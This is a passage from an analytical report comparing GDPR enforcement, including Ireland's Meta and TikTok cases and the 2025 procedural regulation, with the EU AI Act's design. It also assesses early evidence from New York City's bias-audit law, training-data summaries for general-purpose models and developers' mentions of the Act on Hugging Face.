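The regulator's defenders can cite the same case as evidence that the system worked, because DPAs disagreed about an unsettled legal question and the EDPB answered it. IAPP's *Ireland's Meta decisions raise complex, fundamental questions* describes the outcome under the heading "One-stop shop at work". Politico's *€390M fine strikes blow to Meta’s ad-fueled business model* reports that the Irish regulator also accused the EDPB of exceeding its powers by ordering a new, "open-ended and speculative" inquiry into all of Facebook and Instagram's data use. The regulator sued the EDPB, but the General Court ruled against it in January 2025.

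Ireland's other main defence is that it has imposed most of Europe's largest GDPR fines. The EDPB's part in those fines weakens this defence. The EDPB ordered the largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, and forced the increase to €390 million. Together these two fines make up 39% of the Irish total up to April 2026. But the Irish regulator opened its inquiries into TikTok and Google itself, and an authority that protected technology companies would be unlikely to impose fines of €530 million and €403 million.

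The argument that careful decisions take time has more support. Technology companies appeal almost every decision, and a court can send one back if the regulator did not properly consider the company's evidence, as happened in the TikTok case. Cases outside the one-stop shop can also be slow. France's recent cookie fines took between two and six years. But the need for care does not explain why a complaint about one clause in Meta's terms took about three years to reach a draft decision.

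A lack of resources explains part of the delay. For a 2024 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff from DPAs in all 27 member states. It found that many DPAs lacked the staff and money to do everything the GDPR requires, and that the volume of complaints left them less time for investigations of their own. Ireland's regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% from the year before, and concluded about 4,400 fewer than it received. It had asked for another €10 million a year to hire staff, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

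Under the one-stop shop, a staff shortage at one national regulator can delay cases across Europe. If Ireland's regulator lacks investigators, Facebook users in Austria and Belgium wait longer too, and their governments cannot fix this by giving their own DPAs more money. But staff shortages do not explain the Irish regulator's legal position on Meta's advertising. On the evidence of that case, Ireland was a bottleneck partly because of its own choices and partly because the GDPR sent so many of the largest cases to one authority without setting a deadline.

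### Did the fines stop data transfers?

A regulator can also order a company to change what it does, which may matter more than the fine. The Irish regulator did this in two cases about sending Europeans' data abroad.

Meta's case concerned its transfers of European Facebook users' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies might gain access to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the main legal arrangement for such transfers in 2020. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers within about five months. In July, before the deadline, the European Commission approved a new arrangement with the US government that allowed Meta to continue the transfers.

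The new arrangement gave Europeans some additional protection from American surveillance, so the law produced a change. The fine probably had little to do with that change, because the EU and the US had agreed on the outline in March 2022, before the fine was imposed. Meta kept sending the data and was still appealing the fine in 2026.

In TikTok's case, employees in China could access European users' data remotely. The regulator decided in 2025 that TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to that in the EU. It fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok said the Chinese authorities had never asked it for such data and it had never given them any.

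An appeal automatically postpones a fine but not an order of this kind, according to the Irish High Court's judgment *2025 IEHC 619* (2025). TikTok therefore asked the court to pause the order. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, TikTok argued that compliance would cost billions of euros, most of which it could not recover if it won, while the regulator pointed to the rights of 159 million monthly users. The High Court granted the pause in November 2025. RTÉ reports that the court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the harm to TikTok nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court left the pause in place in April 2026.

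TikTok estimated that the order would have cost it several times as much as the fine. That gave the company a strong reason to fight the order and the judges a reason to pause it. Regulators may therefore have the most trouble enforcing the orders that would most change a company's conduct. Pauses may become harder to get, though, because the Supreme Court also said that applicants need a strong case, according to Matheson's *Raising the bar*.

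In June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law. It rejected TikTok's argument that a company only needs to satisfy itself that data will be safe abroad. The court held that a regulator may check whether the company's assessment "in fact demonstrates what it purports to demonstrate", as Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains. The regulator only has to find a gap in that assessment and does not have to carry out its own study of Chinese law.

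This is one of the clearest GDPR rulings against purely formal compliance. A company that has the required assessment on file can still lose if the assessment is poorly reasoned, and the regulator can prove that it is without redoing all the company's work.

But the court also cancelled the order to suspend the transfers, because the regulator had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures did not justify a milder order. The regulator now has to reconsider. According to Halpin, in *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, the regulator's chair, Des Hogan, said that any new sanctions would require a fresh process and that TikTok could appeal again. Until then, TikTok can keep sending the data, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s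 China data-transfer ban*.

TikTok changed some of its practices before the regulator's decision. Its October 2021 privacy policy did not name China as a destination for European data, but the December 2022 version named the countries involved. It also introduced a programme called Project Clover, which includes replacing identifying details with codes. The inquiry probably contributed to these changes, although TikTok was also under political pressure over its Chinese ownership. Google and Shein also changed their cookie practices in France during investigations, before the fines.

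Neither transfer case shows that a large, late fine stopped the conduct it punished. The fines may still deter other companies, which see the amounts and can't be sure of winning on appeal. There is little evidence of this, because outsiders can't see most data transfers the way they can see a cookie banner.

### New deadlines from April 2027

EU lawmakers adopted Regulation 2025/2518 on 26 November 2025 to speed up the stages before a case reaches court (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). Differences between national procedures had slowed DPAs' joint work, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. The regulation entered into force in January 2026 but covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027 (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*), so cases already under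 way will continue under the old rules.

The main changes are:

- All DPAs will apply the same test of whether a complaint contains enough information to proceed.
- The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send the other DPAs a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases.
- If the company has already stopped the alleged violation, the DPA can close the complaint early, although the person who complained can object. Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* describes this as one of the biggest changes.

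Under these deadlines, the Irish regulator would have had to send the other DPAs a draft decision on Meta's advertising by about August 2020, even with the full extension. It would also have had to show them its legal reasoning earlier, so they could have raised objections earlier.

Early closure can bring people relief quickly and free investigators for harder cases, but a company that expects it may continue an illegal practice until someone complains and then stop without a penalty. While lawmakers were still negotiating the regulation, noyb argued that its complicated steps would use up the time of DPAs that already have too little. The deadlines do not add staff, and an authority short of investigators may meet them by investigating less thoroughly, which would make its decisions easier to overturn.

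The regulation also does not speed up the courts. The Irish regulator decided the WhatsApp case in under three years, but the appeals were still pending more than four and a half years later.

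## Where does the AI Act copy the GDPR's design, and where does it differ?

Like the GDPR, the AI Act relies on organisations to assess their own risks, record the assessment and show it to a regulator on request. It adds a check before sale, technical standards that spell out the legal duties, and a central regulator for general-purpose AI models. It has no one-stop shop for most other systems, so one country's regulator can't hold up cases for everyone, as Ireland's could under the GDPR. Outsiders can check much less of what the AI Act requires than of what the GDPR requires, and the Act gives people weaker rights to complain and no right to claim damages.

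### Duties that follow the GDPR's pattern

A company that relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR decides for itself whether those interests outweigh the rights of the people whose data it uses. The provider of a high-risk AI system makes a similar judgement about harm. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and keep the remaining risk at a level "judged to be acceptable" (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The article does not define that level, so a provider that wants to launch has room to conclude that the risk is acceptable, much like the companies whose privacy staff told noyb that risk assessments have a predefined outcome.

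The risk file must be based on testing, which a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) need not include. Providers must test a system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This should make it harder to fill the file with general statements, because an inspector can repeat a test. But providers choose the metrics, so a seller of hiring software could set and meet a target for overall accuracy even if most of the errors affect women. The Act's data rules separately require providers to look for possible bias, but they set no limit on differences between groups.

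The Act's notices also resemble the GDPR's. Deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. A job applicant would learn that software had helped to rank the applications but, unlike a website visitor who can reject cookies, could not refuse. After a rejection, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This right may be more useful than the notice, because someone outside the organisation reads the explanation and can dispute it.

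Like the GDPR, the AI Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities, and Zhou expects them to be as inconsistent as the data protection authorities (DPAs). Spain set up a single market surveillance authority, while Finland proposed ten existing agencies, including its energy and medicines regulators. In the GDPR's first three years, Germany, Spain and Italy imposed just over half of Europe's 2,208 fines, and seven countries imposed fewer than ten each. Those counts partly reflect country size, but resources differed too. Germany's DPAs employed almost 1,200 people, compared with an average of 50 in Belgium, Croatia and Romania. A country that struggled to hire privacy specialists will probably find it even harder to hire people who can test a machine learning model. Figueiredo reports that Cian O'Brien of the Irish regulator named guidance and cooperation between regulators as ways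 to keep national practice consistent.

Both laws tie fines to turnover. *The EU AI Act's enforcement provisions*, by Hickman and Jha, points out that the AI Act's highest ceiling is 1.75 times the GDPR's. That ceiling applies only to banned practices, and the one for high-risk systems is lower than the GDPR's top ceiling. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion under the AI Act for failing to manage the risks of its hiring software, and up to €2 billion under the GDPR for using applicants' data unlawfully. Hickman and Jha add that a single incident could lead to penalties under both laws.

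Maximum fines are a poor guide to actual fines if authorities calculate them differently. In the GDPR's early years, according to Zhou, the Irish regulator took Twitter's turnover from its annual report, while the Norwegian regulator estimated the turnover of the dating app Grindr from online articles. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted detailed guidelines on calculating fines only in 2023. When Zhou wrote in 2025, nobody had issued comparable guidelines for the AI Act.

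### Conformity assessment and technical standards

The GDPR lets most companies start using data without an outside check of their plans. The AI Act's conformity assessment comes before the sale, but a provider of hiring software does it itself, by checking its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the symbol manufacturers put on toys and machines to declare that the products meet EU rules.

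The signature makes the provider legally responsible for the system's compliance. It also sets a fixed point at which managers have to ask whether the tests exist and the file is complete. The GDPR has no equivalent for ordinary data processing. But no independent party confirms that the file is accurate. The European Commission can later require an outside body to assess hiring software, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough qualified bodies exist.

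The Act also changes who works out what the rules mean. Regulators and courts spent years interpreting the GDPR's broad terms, such as "freely given" consent. Under the AI Act, Europe's standards bodies turn requirements such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into technical procedures. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. A provider may use another method but must then show that it meets the Act's requirements.

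Standards could give companies the kind of specific instruction that worked for consent banners, but most are still being developed. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Quality management is mainly about how a company organises and records its work, so companies can satisfy that part of the Act largely through documentation.

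Partly because of these delays, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, less than seven weeks before they were due to start, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The GDPR's start date never moved. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than necessary, while those that had waited lost nothing, which may encourage more companies to wait next time.

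In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo argues that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. This criticism is fair for hiring software, whose provider must still meet much the same requirements, only later. It is less fair for enforcement, because the amendments gave the AI Office substantial new powers.

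In Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance, courts and regulators come to accept the structures that companies create as proof that the companies obey the law. The AI Act's presumption of conformity for systems that meet harmonised standards makes part of that acceptance a legal rule. If a standard consists mainly of procedures, a company can follow all of them, sell a biased system and still start any dispute in a strong position.

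But a shared standard also gives each company's lawyers less room for interpretation, and authorities can act if the standard is weak. They can report that it is inadequate, and they can require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The second power directly addresses the gap between formal and substantive compliance, and DPAs have nothing quite like it.

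### A hiring system from risk file to inspection

Suppose that, after the high-risk duties start in December 2027, a software company sells a city council a program that ranks job applications. The company's tests showed that the program ranks women below equally qualified men. With a launch date approaching, the company wrote in its risk file that the difference was "within normal variation".

The company must complete its technical documentation before the sale and keep it for ten years. The documentation includes the risk assessment, the test results and a description of how the company checked its data for bias. Nobody outside the company receives it automatically. The engineers who ran the tests would recognise a false description of them, and the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report such breaches.

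**Conformity assessment.** The company then assesses its own documentation, possibly with the same managers who approved the wording. The council receives the program with a CE mark and instructions for use, which must state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. If the council insists on separate figures for men and women before it signs the contract, it could uncover the problem before the program has ranked anyone.

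**Registration.** Under the AI Act, the company enters its hiring program in a public EU database. The council registers its own use and may not use a program that is missing from the database. A journalist can therefore find out which public bodies use which hiring software, whereas the GDPR's records of processing stay in each organisation's files. The database also includes the instructions for use, so outsiders can read the company's accuracy claims but not the test results behind them.

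Because the council is a public body, it must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the program. The assessment describes how, when and how often the council will use the program, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the program, and what the council will do if the risks materialise. A supermarket chain that bought the same program would not have to write one, although the GDPR might well require it to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

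The council bases its account of the risks partly on what the company has told it, and the Act lets it rely on an existing assessment by the provider. The council can therefore repeat the company's false description in its own assessment in good faith. The council notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and enters a summary in the public database, but it doesn't need the authority's approval.

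Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights. In some ways this duty is weaker than the GDPR's duty to write a data protection impact assessment. The Act does not list necessity or proportionality among the required contents, so a council using an AI program never has to explain why it needs the program. Article 27 also has no equivalent of the GDPR's duty to consult the regulator when a high risk remains.

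The council assigns a recruiter to oversee the program. The recruiter must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the provider must design the program so that the recruiter can override it. These requirements don't ensure that the recruiter ever does. Someone who approves 200 rankings in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. The Act warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but a job description and a training certificate don't show whether the recruiter is really overseeing the program. The program's logs, which the council must normally keep for at least six months, might show this if they record how often the recruiter changes a ranking.

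An authority inspecting a program can demand all the documentation and the data the company used to train and test it. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. An inspector who reran the company's tests would probably find the difference in results between men and women, but only if the authority had a reason to investigate and someone able to run the tests.

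| Step | What an outsider can see | Who could notice the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk file | Nothing | The company's engineers |
| Conformity assessment | The CE mark and the signed declaration | The company's compliance staff, or a buyer who asks for test data |
| Registration | The program's purpose, instructions and public-sector users | Researchers or rivals who can test the program |
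| Fundamental rights impact assessment | A summary, if the deployer is a public authority | Council staff who question the company's figures |
| Human oversight | A notice that the council uses AI | The recruiter, or anyone who can analyse the logs |
| Inspection | The outcome, if the authority publishes it | Inspectors who repeat the tests |

### What can outsiders detect?

A crawler can detect within seconds that a website has no reject button. The next visitor will find the same thing, and the site's owner can hardly dispute it. This made the large crawls and noyb's letters possible.

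Bias in hiring software shows up only as a pattern across many decisions. Suppose the council receives 100 applications, half from women and half from equally qualified men, and the program shortlists 15 men and 10 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With 400 applications and a shortlist of 60 men and 40 women, the probability falls to about one in fifty. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, and a small employer may never have enough applications to detect bias. The software company is best placed to detect it because it could combine results from all its customers, but it also has the most to lose from finding it.

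Outside researchers could test an AI hiring program by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But this takes far longer than crawling websites to check GDPR compliance, and an employer could blame any difference in the results on its recruiters rather than the program.

Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, also expect breaches of AI rules to be harder to prove. To act against an AI developer under the GDPR, a data protection authority has to show only that the company trained its model on personal data without an adequate legal basis. They find it much less clear how a regulator would prove that a company had not done enough to reduce risks. In their view, the Act's broader weakness is that it relies on AI companies to define their own standards for reducing and documenting risk. They suggest that lawmakers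 may have accepted this because they feared that regulators lacked the expertise to set those standards.

They were writing about a draft, and this example concerned general-purpose models, for which the final Act has a separate chapter of duties and enforcement powers. Their objection is also weaker if the company carries the burden of proof. The Act requires a provider to demonstrate that its high-risk system complies when an authority makes a reasoned request. The Irish TikTok judgment let the regulator rely on gaps in TikTok's own assessment. If courts follow that reasoning, an authority could act against the hiring company because its test results don't support the phrase "within normal variation", though the authority would still have to obtain and read the file first.

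Some breaches of the AI Act will be easy to prove. Its article headed "Formal non-compliance" lists faults such as a missing CE mark, declaration or registration, and unavailable technical documentation. An authority with few staff can check most of these quickly and can take a product off the market if the provider does not correct them. But an authority that mainly looks for missing items will reward organisations for producing them, as with France's orders to municipalities that had no data protection officer.

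Outsiders can check compliance with other parts of the Act, as they can with consent banners. Anyone can see whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine, and researchers can test whether an image generator marks its output or produces sexual images of real people. The GDPR's record suggests that companies will change fastest in these areas, where campaign groups can collect their own evidence.

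### Complaints, compensation and incident reports

Under the GDPR, people can complain to a DPA, claim damages, and take the DPA to court if it does not handle their complaint. The AI Act's section on remedies has only three articles, which cover complaints, explanations of individual decisions and the protection of whistleblowers. But any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain under the Act, so a group such as noyb could do so in its own name without finding a victim to represent.

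Under the AI Act, the authority only has to take a complaint into account in its surveillance work and follow its own procedures. The person who complains isn't guaranteed a decision, and this section of the Act creates no right to damages. Grounds for suspicion are also hard to find when the risk file is confidential, because the privacy group noyb can't scan it as it scanned websites.

Rejected applicants can still use other laws. A CV is personal data, so the GDPR lets them request a copy of what the employer holds, complain to a DPA and seek damages. They may also have a discrimination claim. Wolff and colleagues think regulators may come to prefer the GDPR when they act against AI companies, leaving the AI Act more "symbolic" than actively enforced. Part of their evidence is that many of the largest GDPR fines at the time concerned data breaches, which regulators could already punish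 under the 1995 directive.

The later fines on Meta and TikTok fit that description poorly, because they concerned advertising and transfers abroad. But they still support the broader point that regulators start with familiar rules, since the 1995 directive also restricted transfers and required a legal basis for using data. Likewise, a market surveillance authority that has never assessed algorithmic bias may well leave a hiring case to the data protection authority.

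The AI Act gives one group of outsiders a way to investigate that the GDPR lacks. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority and, if that is not enough, ask the authority to organise a technical test. This could be the most promising route for the hiring example, provided the body and the authority work together. A body that hears from many rejected applicants may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

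Providers must also report serious incidents themselves. They normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only ten if someone has died and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty covers more kinds of harm than the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, which applies only to breaches of data security. It includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by hiring software could count.

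The reporting duty works best for events that someone is bound to notice, such as an injury or a power cut. A company that never compares its system's results for men and women won't find sex discrimination to report. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, but providers design that monitoring themselves.

### Taking a system off the market

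If an authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can ban the system from its national market. This would threaten most companies more than a fine, because they would lose sales immediately.

DPAs already have a similar power, since they can ban a company from processing data. Italy's regulator used it against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over four possible GDPR violations. According to Wolff and colleagues, OpenAI made changes and the regulator let the service resume on 28 April, although the changes did not appear to address all of the regulator's concerns. OpenAI responded within a month, while the cases against Meta and Google took years. But a court may pause an expensive order, as one did for TikTok, and the AI Act does not rule that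 out for national orders.

The larger difference is in cross-border cases. Under the AI Act, an authority in any country where a system is on sale can investigate it, wherever the provider has its headquarters. An authority that bans a system informs the others. If neither they nor the Commission object within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must also take suitable action. If there is an objection, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, authorities other than the lead authority often waited years to see a draft decision.

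Zhou sees the lack of a one-stop shop as a weakness, because companies may have to deal with many authorities at once. That would be a burden, especially for small providers. But Zhou also reports concerns that technology companies chose their main EU establishment to suit their interests. According to a Politico investigation, Amazon managers in Seattle kept control over some decisions that its Luxembourg unit should have made. A provider gains much less from choosing a lenient regulator if the other 26 countries can act without that regulator. The AI Act seems to improve on the GDPR here, although the deadlines start only once an authority has taken action, and the Act can't force a passive authority to open a case.

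### One AI Office instead of 27 regulators

For general-purpose models, the Act removes the national authorities' role almost entirely. The AI Office can evaluate a model through technical access, including to its source code, and the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Independent scientists on an official panel can alert the Office to a danger, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its provider. Because both groups can test a model directly, a misleading safety document about a model is easier to challenge than one about hiring software.

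Zhou concludes that central supervision leaves no room for the inconsistent decisions and poor cooperation that weakened the GDPR. This is convincing for inconsistency, because a single authority avoids legal disputes like the one between Ireland and the other DPAs over Meta. The argument is weaker for delay, because the AI Act sends every case about general-purpose models to one office, much as the GDPR sent most of the largest cases to Ireland. If that office lacks staff or prefers to negotiate, no national authority can take over.

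The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also pursues industrial and trade policy, whereas the GDPR requires DPAs to be independent of government. Political pressure could therefore affect the AI Office's enforcement more easily than that of 27 separate authorities. But the Commission has more resources than any small country's regulator, and the 2026 amendments let the AI Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems it supervises.

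The amendments also weaken another of Zhou's criticisms, that the Act does not require authorities to publish their enforcement decisions. The AI Office must now publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty. The Act places no such general duty on national authorities, so people may learn more about a case against a large AI company than about one against the seller of a hiring program. An unpublished decision can't influence other companies the way the cookie fines on Google and Facebook did.

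### Is product-safety law a better comparison?

Zhou describes the GDPR as a law on fundamental rights and the AI Act as a law on product safety. The Act's mechanisms fit that description, since conformity assessments, CE marks, harmonised standards and market surveillance all come from the rules for physical products. The GDPR's record contains little direct evidence about how well these mechanisms work, so the way companies handled cookie banners is weak evidence that they will ignore technical standards.

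The product comparison works best for AI in physical products such as medical devices. Many of these already go through an outside assessment, their makers have experience with technical files, and doctors and patients are likely to notice if a device injures someone. Manufacturers also have a strong commercial reason to avoid recalls. A website that earns money from tracking operates under very different conditions, so the GDPR's record is probably too pessimistic a guide for these products.

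Hiring software goes through the same kind of legal procedure but lacks most of those safeguards. No outside body checks it, and a biased ranking leaves no visible injury. Engineers can agree on how hot a toaster's casing may get, but there is no similar agreement on how to measure a difference between men and women in the rankings, or on how large a difference is acceptable. Any harm falls on applicants rather than on the employer who buys the software, much as website tracking affects visitors rather than the advertisers who pay for it. The GDPR is the closer comparison for these systems, especially the record of impact assessments that outsiders never read.

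Neither product safety rules nor the GDPR's data protection impact assessments fit general-purpose models well. Both examine something with a known purpose, but a company that releases a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it. Wolff and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to assess such a model's risks meaningfully. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to keep evaluating them and reducing the risks they find, so the quality of those evaluations matters more than whether the documentation was complete at release.

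## What have the first AI rules in force produced?

The early results mostly fit the GDPR's record. A 2023 study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted the required bias audit. In January 2026, researchers found no training-data summaries from six of the best-known AI model providers, five months after the AI Act began to require them for new models. Social media platforms now label much AI-generated content automatically but still miss most deepfakes. The fastest change followed a 2023 Italian order under the GDPR. OpenAI altered ChatGPT within a month of its suspension. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the AI Act's bans or its AI literacy duty.

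### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest existing test of the AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring software. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027. Enforcement of the New York law began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also post the results online and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

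The audits report impact ratios, which are the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The law relies on applicants, other regulators and the threat of lawsuits to make employers hire more fairly in response to the published figures.

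*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how many employers posted anything. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the study was a joint project of Consumer Reports, Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

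| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. They also missed at least two audits, which the researchers found by emailing the employers. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the count. Most of the other employers on the list had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops or restaurants.

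Even the documents that existed were of little use to applicants. Students often clicked through more than 15 pages without finding one, and none of the audits explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those people reach. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Outsiders cannot see that process, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's view of it.

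The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the rules, or might have an audit it prefers not to publish. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did.

Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere. That changed how it hired, though nobody knows whether the human recruiters who replaced the software were fairer.

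The published results also look selective. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools, perhaps most, score below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, for unknown reasons. An employer with bad results has a reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost it far more than the city's maximum fine of $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

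The AI Act gives providers similar discretion, but they must register any listed system they judge not to be high-risk. EU authorities will therefore at least have a list of the companies that claimed the exemption, which New York's regulator lacks.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

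The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as auditor independence and data quality. The city had picked the 32 companies from lists of employers known to have published audits, so its review could not find employers that had failed to post a required audit.

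The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits, expect stricter enforcement. The refusals make that doubtful, because the department will still depend on complaints from applicants who rarely know that a covered tool has assessed them.

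### The AI Act's bans and literacy duty

The AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, but no one has published a count of the systems that companies withdrew or redesigned because of them. Such a count would be difficult because companies have no reason to announce that they dropped a plan for emotion recognition at work, and strong reason to keep quiet if they went ahead. The ban on sexual deepfakes should be easier to study, because researchers can test image generators directly, but it has applied only since 2 December 2026.

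There is no good measurement of AI literacy either. Counting training courses would show only formal compliance. A more useful study would test whether trained staff catch more of an AI system's errors than untrained staff.

### Training-data summaries and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose AI models have had to publish a summary of their training data using the AI Office's template. The summary helps copyright holders and people whose data a model may contain to enforce their rights. Outsiders can easily check whether a summary exists, much as they can check whether a website's cookie banner has a reject button.

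Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries until January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, although many large providers had released updated models since the duty to publish summaries began. Among other providers, they found four labelled summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five against 242 criteria.

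| Model and provider | Transparency score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik, SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's document left out whole sections. On the template's question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as the required summary, so the low scores may partly reflect its different purpose. Outsiders cannot check most of the answers against the training data, so the scores measure how well each document fills in the template.

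The template was usable, because a Swiss research project and a Polish volunteer group both completed it well. But the providers that completed it well also had little to lose by doing so. Bria AI, for example, reports that it trains only on licensed data, while a company that copied much of the web could give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit by filling it in. Websites responded similarly to the GDPR, cutting tracking most where they earned least from it.

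The AI Office could not fine anyone over a missing summary until August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the duty required. There seems to be no comparable count since the AI Office gained its powers, so it is unclear whether the threat of fines has changed the large providers' behaviour.

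Even complete summaries may reveal less than lawmakers hoped. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that lists of what a dataset contains leave out the practices, standards and reasoning that shaped it. For example, a summary can name the websites a company copied without explaining why it kept some pages and discarded others.

Providers can also sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties that the Commission published in July 2025. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the one on transparency, which covers training-data summaries. Companies can thus use the Code to demonstrate compliance with some duties and not others. No one has independently measured whether signing the Code has changed how companies test their models or which models they release.

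### What developers write about the AI Act

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and demonstration apps. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched its public pages up to September 2026 for references to the Act. It found relevant references on 1,394 of more than 4.2 million description pages, or 0.033%. About four in five were statements about compliance or responsibility, often a single sentence. Some developers declared that they complied, and others told users that compliance was the users' responsibility. Few explained how they had met any requirement.

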